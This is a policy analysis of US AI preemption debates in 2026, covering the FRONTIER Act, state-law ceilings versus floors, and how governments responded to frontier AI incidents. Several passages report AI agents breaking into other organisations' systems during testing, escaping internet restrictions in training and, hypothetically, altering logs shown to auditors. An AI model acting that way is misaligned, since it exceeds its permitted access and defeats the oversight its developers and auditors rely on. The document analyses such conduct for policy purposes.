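By this point, supporters of preemption accepted that a national standard should come soon, though in 2025 they had asked for a decade without state rules and proposed no federal ones. The dispute was shifting from timing to what that standard should require and whether states could go further.

### A three-year freeze

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that they wanted a policy "built to last" and thought both parties had to write it.

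The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about their use or deployment. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, and outside organisations would have audited them twice a year.

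The expiry date matters because Congress often fails to act. If Congress is deadlocked, a temporary freeze lapses and the states regain their powers, but a freeze with no end date stays in force. Congress could renew a temporary freeze, but renewal isn't automatic. The same draft would have extended a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, whose long-term renewal had stalled partly because of political objections.

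Two technology trade associations supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, criticised its preemption clause, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the clause in court to strike down state measures. The wording would have left room for such challenges because development and deployment overlap. If a state required developers to test a model before release, the state would say it was regulating deployment, while the developer would say the state was regulating development.

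### What the FRONTIER Act would require

According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the draft's sponsors split it into 11 bills because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. Like SB 53, the *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It sorts their developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

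| Developer | Revenue and AI development spending over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

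The spending test would include many start-ups that California's revenue test leaves out. It would still miss a laboratory that raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing.

The bill would do more than SB 53 in several other ways. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for large developers' frameworks and review those requirements every year. Any frontier developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

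The yearly auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, as auditors in Illinois will. The licensed organisation would judge whether the framework was good enough, and report at least every six months. SB 53 leaves that judgment to the developer. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. This standard could permit serious danger. A model expected to bring $200 billion of benefits would pass even if it had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, because the expected damage is $100 billion.

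The assessors would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved willful misconduct. They could lose their licences if they approved inadequate safeguards, so their diligence would depend mainly on the under secretary.

In an emergency, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A first order would last at most 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 unless the secretary renewed it based on new findings. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground that a catastrophe was imminent. This limit would protect companies from improvised orders, but it would leave the decision with one member of the cabinet.

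### Section 9(b)

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect children, and decide how their own agencies use it.

"New" obligations could mean ones that go beyond the federal obligations or ones that a state adopts after the federal law. SB 53 would survive under the second meaning. The sponsors probably intended the first, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers would seem to survive under either meaning, because it does not fit any of the three areas.

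Some supporters of stronger rules preferred this clause to the one in the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Section 9(b) does cover fewer subjects than the June freeze, but as introduced it had no expiry date and would have lasted until Congress repealed it. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia attacked a three-year limit at a debate in December, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Either he or the reporter attributed that limit to the new bill, but the ban in the bill as introduced had no such limit.

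The ban also covers companies that the federal duties do not. Those duties begin at 10^26 operations, but Section 9 defines an AI developer as almost anyone who builds, trains or owns a model. A company that trained a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would have no duties under the federal bill, and a state could not make it report an incident either. California can now require a company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years to publish a safety framework, if it has trained a large enough model. The federal bill would not require that company to publish one, and would stop California from doing so.

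The under secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years but may only raise them, which would widen this gap. Raising them makes sense if training costs grow and harmless models start to exceed the thresholds. But if cheaper training methods produced dangerous models below the thresholds, as the success of DeepSeek's R1 suggests they might, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

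### A floor instead of a ceiling

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. The midterm elections then gave Democrats control of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption". The bill would override state laws that protect people less than it does and keep those that protect them more. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors.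 Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

She would still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. The president could also veto a floor, and his administration has said that a national framework "can succeed only if it is applied uniformly". If every member voted, overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

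Under a floor, someone would also have to decide which state laws are more protective. If federal law requires two audits a year and a state requires one longer audit by a stricter examiner, reasonable people could disagree about which is more protective. Congress could reduce lawsuits by comparing particular duties, such as reporting deadlines, instead of whole laws.

### A state that wants a stricter audit

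Suppose investigators in one state discover in 2028 that AI agents can alter the activity logs their developers show to auditors. The state wants developers to keep a second set of logs on a system the agents cannot reach, and to give auditors access to it.

Under the ceiling in the bill as introduced, the state could not require this, because it would be a new obligation about audits. It could take its evidence to the under secretary, who could add the second logs to the federal minimum requirements. If she agreed, the rule would apply nationwide, probably sooner than if fifty legislatures had to consider it. But if she disagreed, or served an administration that disliked regulation, the state would have to persuade Congress. In the meantime, it could sue a developer under its general laws, but probably only after someone had been harmed. The state could not require any audit of a developer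 too small for the federal audits.

If federal law set only a floor, the state could pass the law at once. A developer might sue, perhaps arguing that a second set of logs gives hackers another target and so protects nobody. If the law survived, other states and the under secretary could see how well it worked before copying it. If it proved useless, that state's legislature could repeal it on its own. But the developer would probably keep the second logs for all its models, because training a separate model for one state would make little sense. The strictest state could therefore set a national rule that voters elsewhere never chose.

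Suppose the June draft's freeze had been in effect for ten months when the investigators made their discovery. The state would have to wait another 26 months, longer than the 6 to 18 months in which Dean Ball thought a model might go from nearly harmless to catastrophic. It could use the time to write the law and train auditors, but the law could take effect only if Congress did not renew the freeze. The draft would also let the state try to regulate the agents once they were released, but this would not cover agents still in testing, as OpenAI's were when they broke into Hugging Face.

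### Which mistakes each system preserves

A federal ceiling is an unusually strong form of legal lock-in because it applies to everyone who might otherwise correct the federal rule. When one state writes a bad law, other states can write better ones and Congress can learn from them. A ceiling prevents states from trying alternatives, so people may take longer to notice that the federal rule is badly written. Federal tobacco law had this effect in the 1960s, when weak warnings on cigarette packets displaced the stronger ones some states wanted.

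Even so, the ten-year moratorium would have been a stronger lock-in than Section 9(b), because it would have kept an absence of rules in place and left no official able to write any. The FRONTIER Act would at least let the under secretary tighten some requirements every year, and a preemptive federal law with an active regulator may be easier to correct than fifty neglected state statutes. But that depends on the regulator staying active, and a new administration can quickly lose interest, as the fate of Biden's executive order shows. The Act's limited coverage would be especially hard to correct, because neither the states nor the under secretary could expand it.

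The industry replies that differing state rules also cause problems. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association CCIA, cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may keep to do it. He also warned that states might define AI products differently, and that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult. CCIA estimates that federal preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that it expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

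These costs are modest for the frontier laws so far. Hardly any small business trains a model with 10^26 operations. California and New York use the same thresholds, and a developer can meet both states' deadlines by reporting an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and within 72 hours otherwise. But the costs could grow. Butler suggested that courts could settle direct conflicts between state and federal rules in the ordinary way, but that would not help a company facing conflicting rules from two states. If twenty states each required their own audit, they would also use up the time of the few people qualified to do one. A federal floor could avoid some of this by requiring states to accept a federally licensed auditor's report, while letting them add their own questions.

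Suppose the federal government has a 30% chance of adding a missing protection within two years, and each of five active states has a 20% chance, all independent of one another. If federal law is a ceiling that states can't exceed, the chance that anyone adds the protection is 30%. If it is a floor that states can exceed, the chance is about 77%. The industry has a better argument about rules that are too strict. Suppose all five states have adopted a useless requirement, and each independently has a 50% chance of repealing it. A company is free of the requirement only if every state repeals it, which has about a 3% chance of happening. If the requirement were a single federal rule with the same chance of repeal, the company would have a 50% chance of being free of it.

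Assuming that states act independently exaggerates both results, since states copy one another and hear from the same lobbyists. Still, a federal ceiling tends to preserve rules that are too weak, while a federal floor tends to preserve rules that are too strict. For catastrophic risk, a rule that is too weak is usually the worse mistake, because a company with $5 billion in revenue can recover the cost of an unnecessary audit, but people may never recover from an accident that a better audit would have prevented. For AI laws where the possible harm is smaller and many of the companies are small, uniform rules may be worth more than states' freedom to make stricter ones.

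## What governments did in 2026 when the risks became visible

The case for early laws depends on a prediction that frontier AI will become harder to control while governments wait. During 2026, AI agents repeatedly entered or probed other people's computer systems without permission, which gave legislators real examples of one of the dangers. The legislators' response is the best evidence so far on whether waiting makes AI harder to control.

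### How frontier AI could become entrenched

Investment is the easiest kind of entrenchment to measure. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before. Much of this pays for data centres, and companies that have filled them with AI chips will lose a great deal if a law slows the chips' use. The federal government is also making it easier to build more. On 3 December President Trump signed a law that speeds up the approval of energy and infrastructure projects and limits who can sue to stop them (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). Power stations last for decades, so utilities that build them for data centres will want the demand to continue.

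Users' dependence is growing too. In Census Bureau surveys, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Some firms build a particular model into their products. When a federal order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that businesses might lose services that relied on it. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so many customers had an alternative. A government can probably withdraw one model with tolerable disruption, but it would find it much harder to restrict an ability that every leading model has.

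AI companies and their investors also spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million pledged by backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic, by contrast, has given $20 million to a group that favours AI safety rules. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes two cases of private lobbying. In one, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told Trump in a call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. In the other, Anthropic shared a draft bill with lawmakers. The bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reports, and let companies pay the evaluators who checked their models. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of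 it.

Released model weights are the most permanent form of entrenchment. A developer that sells access to a model can change or withdraw it, but nobody can recall downloaded copies, which are like the pollutant in Pindyck's model that never clears. Downloadable models still trailed the leading models in September 2026. Xiaomi said its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored about 46 on Artificial Analysis's index of tests, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Congress will scrutinize companies that host Chinese open-weight models more closely. That could limit the models' commercial use in the United States, but it would not affect copies on private computers or in other countries.

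Finally, rivalry with China gives opponents an argument against almost any domestic rule. Trump presented the December permitting law as a way to compete with China, and he has repeatedly defended AI as essential to keeping the United States the world's leading power. A government in the kind of race Collingridge described will hesitate to slow its own companies unless it can tell whether the other side has slowed too.

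### What governments could still reach

However, there are still so few leading developers that a president can invite the heads of the main American ones to a single meeting, as Trump did in September.

Chip supply is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips used for AI, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories need. Governments can therefore influence AI development by controlling a few exporters. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then. Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping the H200 to China, where it was the most advanced chip the company was allowed to sell.

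Nvidia's experience also shows that an industry's political power can fall. In 2025, with White House support, the company got Congress to drop from the annual defence bill a measure that would have given American firms first claim on AI chips. Senator Jim Banks, who wrote the measure, said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Nvidia's chief executive later briefly lost his job in a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage. In early December 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders agreed to attach three tougher measures on chips and chip-making equipment to the next defence bill. The measures still had to pass, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

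Some developers also chose to pause work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September it paused training, testing and some other uses of its most capable models, and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that the companies' finances may explain the slowdown better than safety does, because OpenAI and Anthropic were spending money so quickly. Whatever the motive, the pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a while and survive, though a company that pauses voluntarily also decides when to resume.

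### An order that lasted a few weeks

The federal government acted most forcefully in June, before the year's best-known break-ins became public. Officials had been worried since Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in the spring, because the model might help attackers exploit software weaknesses faster. In early May the administration was considering requiring developers to get clearance before releasing certain frontier models, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the review of new drugs.

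On 12 June the Commerce Department instead used its power over exports to order Anthropic to deny Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The order arrived at 5.21 p.m. (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*), and Anthropic announced that day that it was disabling both models for everyone. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

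The government evidently still had control over frontier AI. It got a model switched off almost immediately and without a new law, even though Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people used it. Dean Ball had argued in 2024 that federal officials already had this kind of power.

The order was much weaker as regulation. Officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain this concern in detail. It said the weaknesses it had seen were minor, that other public models could find the same software flaws, and that applying such a standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if its description of the letter is right, other developers could not know what would bring a similar order.

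Ramzanali and Lenhart write that the administration lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. The White House had also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and dropped that restriction in the same way. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary regulation. Neither restriction was still in force when the break-ins began to emerge a few weeks later.

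### The break-ins and the responses

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run and within five days announced the wider pause.

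The companies could act within hours or days because they controlled the computers. Public authorities took longer.

| Date in 2026 | Public response | Days since Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | The press reports private White House work with AI companies on safety measures | 20 |
| 24 August | The press reports that a House member wants containment rules in the FRONTIER Act | 39 |
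| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules | 55 |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord | 75 |
| 30 September | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into AI companies | 76 |
| 8 October | The press reports a Senate bill on AI companies that supply the military | 84 |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | 110 |
| 3 December | The White House announces deadlines for carrying out the accord | 140 |

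*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by early August some members of Congress were calling the administration's strategy "ad-hoc". Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a House committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing AI agents (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI about eight weeks after the disclosure. In October a bipartisan Senate bill proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

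Some of these events were not responses to the attack. Elections happen on a fixed date, and Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it might punish a company that misled customers about safety, but it cannot use that power to write a full set of safety standards for frontier models.

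The European Union requested information from developers. It could do this without a new law because its AI Act already put duties on developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that gives it misleading answers.

Proposals moved slowly in Washington. On 15 September, two months after the disclosure, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Eleven other AI bills had left committee, but none had reached the House floor. Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, called the process "frustratingly slow", according to Saxena.

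### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors and form board committees to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The companies agreed on 3 December to a set of deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, each was to form an internal team, hire an auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for keeping models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027, more than six months after the Hugging Face attack became public. The companies would "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

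These measures are useful, and the one about unexpected access addresses what went wrong in July. An agreement among six companies is also quicker to change than a statute. But each company will choose its own auditor, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI regulatory body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American securities brokers regulate themselves. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces federal securities laws and works under a government agency that must approve its rules. An AI body without similar laws and a similar agency behind it would have much less authority over a company that disagreed with it.

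### The November elections

AI mattered more to voters than it ever had before. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates. Democrats won both houses of Congress and took six governorships from Republicans, giving them a majority of governors for the first time since 2011. They also won attorney general's offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio. Some of the first effects of the election may come from the states, because attorneys general enforce state AI laws and can sue under more general laws.

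The poll does not show that voters wanted rules against catastrophic risk. According to WilmerHale, candidates campaigned on worries about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A new member of Congress could reasonably conclude that data centres were a more urgent problem than catastrophic risk.

Democrats had not agreed on how to proceed by early December. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their own authority. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, had led an earlier effort in 2023, when he held nine private meetings on AI for senators and technology executives. Hickok and Rotenberg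 (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, say these meetings led to a report that favoured new funding and included little about guardrails. They think the secrecy contributed to the failure of later bills because the public could not learn why the bills were needed. Schumer blames Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

The parties also showed signs of agreement. Ted Cruz, who had led the attempt to freeze state AI laws, said he hoped both parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. House members from both parties formed a caucus that plans to investigate AI incidents and advise Congress on them, which could make the next response faster. But the president can veto any bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes this because he expects the threat to push Democrats towards lighter rules.

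### No federal safety rule by December

In early December 2026 no federal statute or regulation required frontier developers in general to test their models, report incidents or meet a safety standard. The June order had bound one company for a few weeks. Laws against computer crime and deceptive business practices applied to frontier developers as to any company. The binding rules written specifically for them came from California and the European Union, with more due in New York and Illinois.

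Congress was still passing laws. The permitting law, which had sponsors from both parties, will make new data centres either pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply. This addresses a complaint that voters could check against their monthly bills. The chip measures in the defence bill responded to both parties' fear of China. Congress could therefore make binding rules about the electricity and chips that AI needs, but not yet about how safe the models must be.

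Entrenchment explains only part of that difference. Trump's concern for economic growth and competition with China helped protect the industry, and some companies lobbied him directly. But OpenAI asked for mandatory rules in September and still did not get them, so companies' resistance cannot be the whole explanation. Trump also disliked regulation, and the House moved bills slowly. Both obstacles would have existed even if the industry had been half the size.

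### Ball's three beliefs

Ball had argued that waiting would fail only if AI went suddenly from harmless to catastrophic, nobody controlled the dangerous models, and policymakers stayed indifferent for 6 to 18 months. Advocates of early laws did not need to believe all three conditions would hold, but each can now be compared with what happened.

He found the leap the easiest to believe. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), most people two years earlier knew AI as a tool for looking things up and making images, whereas frontier models could now solve complicated problems by themselves. OpenAI first treated a model as having "High" hacking ability under its own safety policy in February 2026, and put GPT-6 Astra in the top category, "Critical", in September. The seven months between the two are near the short end of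 Ball's window, but the climb, though fast, had a visible intermediate stage. None of the known break-ins caused mass casualties or anything like the $500 million of damage that SB 1047 would have counted as a critical harm. On the evidence so far, developers who tested their models had some warning.

Ball was too confident about control. He had relied on companies to watch their customers, but in 2026 agents escaped while developers were still testing or training them, before any customer was involved. This happened at more than one of the companies he had expected to be careful. The loss of control was temporary, however, and it was not caused by a developer giving away a dangerous model, the possibility he found least likely.

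His most accurate prediction was about indifference. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that he would be "shocked" if frightening new abilities did not change the debate, and they changed it within weeks. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in 2025 that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". He had expected evidence of danger to lead to a better law, probably a federal one, but by December it had led to investigations and promises instead.

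Ball's deadline of eighteen months after the July attack does not pass until January 2028, a year after the new Congress first sits. If Congress passes a well-designed law in 2027, Ball will have been right that there was time, at least for the dangers seen so far. The companies may also avoid a worse accident in the meantime, but no government has made sure that they will.

People who favoured waiting can fairly say that no catastrophe happened, that officials switched off a leading model in an evening, and that the public became more willing to regulate as the industry grew. A simple reading of the power problem would predict the opposite. Advocates of early laws can answer that public concern without a statute left developers to decide what to disclose and when. The public learned of Anthropic's April incident more than three months later. A federal duty to report would have needed little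 foresight and would have given legislators earlier evidence about a problem they were still discussing in December.

The events of 2026 are a reason to lower k, the chance in the earlier illustration of passing a good law once the danger is known. Less than five months of inaction is too little evidence for a precise figure, especially since an election then changed the legislature, but it is evidence against a value as high as 0.9, which would favour waiting.

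### Laws written in a hurry

Legislators responding to a crisis may pass a law so narrow that it deals only with the event in the news. Ramzanali and Lenhart give the example of the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988. After a reporter obtained the video rental history of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, Congress protected video rental histories but did not pass a comprehensive law on what companies could do with personal data. Ramzanali and Lenhart think AI policy is repeating this pattern, and that each hasty fix makes the next one harder. They want Congress to create an expert agency with power over privacy and competition as well as safety. That would fill more gaps than another narrow law, but it would also take longer and give more industries a reason to oppose the bill.

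Alarm can also lead legislators to propose rules that are too broad. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* describes a bill that would suspend the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety requirements. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. Executives who broke the law could spend decades in prison. Someone would have to decide when a model had improved at enough tasks to become illegal. A permanent ban with severe penalties and an uncertain definition does badly on Collingridge's tests, although anyone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone may accept that.

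Fear does not always make governments more cautious. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Americans feared falling behind, and within a year Congress was putting large sums into science and education. A striking advance by a Chinese developer could cause similar fear and make safety rules harder to pass.

Having a draft ready helps protect against bad emergency laws. Obernolte and his co-author, Lori Trahan, published theirs in June, five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Companies, unions and state legislators had time to find faults in it, such as its treatment of state laws. Subramanyam could then propose adding containment rules to an existing bill. This is a strong reason to draft laws early, even for someone who, like Ball, would prefer to enact them late.

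### Harms that bring no clear warning

Waiting for a warning works only if one comes and people understand it. Leicht doubts both in *Against Wake-Up Calls*. Better safeguards could stop ordinary criminals from misusing AI while leaving openings for a determined group with money and skill. The first attack anyone noticed might then be large, without a series of small ones before it.

Leicht also thought that near misses would attract little attention. The Hugging Face attack in 2026 is partial evidence against this, since it injured nobody and still helped to change national politics. But the attack was unusually easy to understand, because agents had broken into a well-known company and their developer said within days that they were probably its own. If criminals use AI to attack a power company, investigators may first see only a skilled attack, and legislators may tighten the rules for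 power companies without asking how the criminals became so skilled. A disease could take much longer to trace. Leicht notes that serious discussion of whether Covid came from a laboratory began years after the worst of the pandemic. He therefore wants policy groups to get better at finding out whether AI contributed to a disaster while people are still paying attention.

The first big warning may also concern the wrong problem. Leicht expects much to depend on which event reaches the public first, because politicians take positions then and rarely start over later. The concerns that candidates took up in the elections give this some support. If Congress comes to see AI mainly as an issue of electricity bills and chatbots for children, the laws and alliances formed around those subjects may give safety advocates little help with frontier models.

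Some effects of AI may never produce an alarming event. Leicht expects employers to create slightly fewer jobs each year, with no month bad enough to make headlines. By the time enough people have lost work to force a response, they will already have suffered harm that an earlier policy might have prevented.

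## Whether safety advocates should take a weak law now

Safety advocates rarely get to choose when a legislature will act, and the bill with enough votes may be much weaker than they think the dangers of frontier AI call for. They can support it and hope to improve it later, or hold out for something better. Even advocates who agree about the dangers have disagreed about which to do.

### The people who accepted less

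Scott Wiener has spoken frankly about why he gave up the stronger parts of SB 1047. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast on AI law, he called that bill a liability law and said, "That didn't fly." He started SB 53 with two of the least disputed parts, protection for whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing centre for researchers and start-ups. He then waited for the expert report that Newsom had commissioned and added its recommendations. "The governor laid out a path, and we followed that path," he said in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* (Zeff, 2025). He ended one of his social media messages announcing the additions with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

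Encode co-sponsored SB 53 but did not think it was sufficient. Nathan Calvin, who had campaigned for SB 1047 at another group before joining Encode, called requiring companies to explain their safety measures a "bare minimum, reasonable step" (TechCrunch, *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*). The Future of Life Institute, which had called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, wanted much more than SB 53. Its head of US policy still applauded the signing, while pointing to public demand for stronger laws (Kleinman, 2025, *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*).

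Anthropic's reason for supporting SB 53 doesn't depend on a stronger law following it. As models become more powerful, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and a legal duty would keep them disclosing. Anthropic also asked for later improvements, including more detail about developers' tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. It already did most of what the bill required, so the bill would change little for Anthropic and would bind its competitors.

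### Campaigners who want much more

PauseAI, an international campaign group, wants governments to stop the training of more powerful AI systems until someone can show that the systems are safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence. SB 53 does neither, and Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that it would not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk found in a model the company has already released.

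MIRI's president, Nate Soares, explained his doubts about modest bills in a personal essay (Soares, 2025, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*). He had advised friends drafting SB 1047 to say openly that AI could cause human extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. After the veto, one of them concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have become law. Soares drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that "people can often tell when you're being fishy." He pointed to Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who described AI regulation as a gift to China or to established companies and did not seem to think anyone's survival was at stake. Soares found this understandable, because people who really expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports.

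Soares admitted that the veto fitted both explanations. SB 53 became law a few months after he wrote, which fits his friend's explanation better. But he cared more about whether politicians understood the danger than whether a particular bill passed, and passing a transparency law doesn't show that they did. He wanted SB 1047's supporters to ask for more, but he didn't argue for defeating the bill.

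Campaigners who refuse a weak bill also need something that legislators want, because a legislator who can pass the bill without them has little reason to strengthen it. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares this with a petition in one small Pennsylvania town, which more than 1,800 people signed and which stopped a proposed data centre.

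### Waiting until the right rule is known

Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 in 2025, partly because new reasoning models had impressed him. He told Wiblin that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules limit what later governments can do. In Wiblin's summary, the wrong rules could leave society stuck with a "brittle" political and economic order.

Ball's example was open models, whose weights anyone can download. He worried that an AI company might become worth $50 trillion and have far too much power, and he thought open models might prevent this by spreading AI's abilities more widely. A law meant to keep dangerous models from criminals could make open models impractical and leave a few companies in control. Those companies would then be strong enough to protect the law that had helped them. Ball didn't claim to know that this would happen, and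 said open models might turn out to be terrible. He argued that a government that can't yet tell whether open models are good or bad shouldn't decide their fate by accident.

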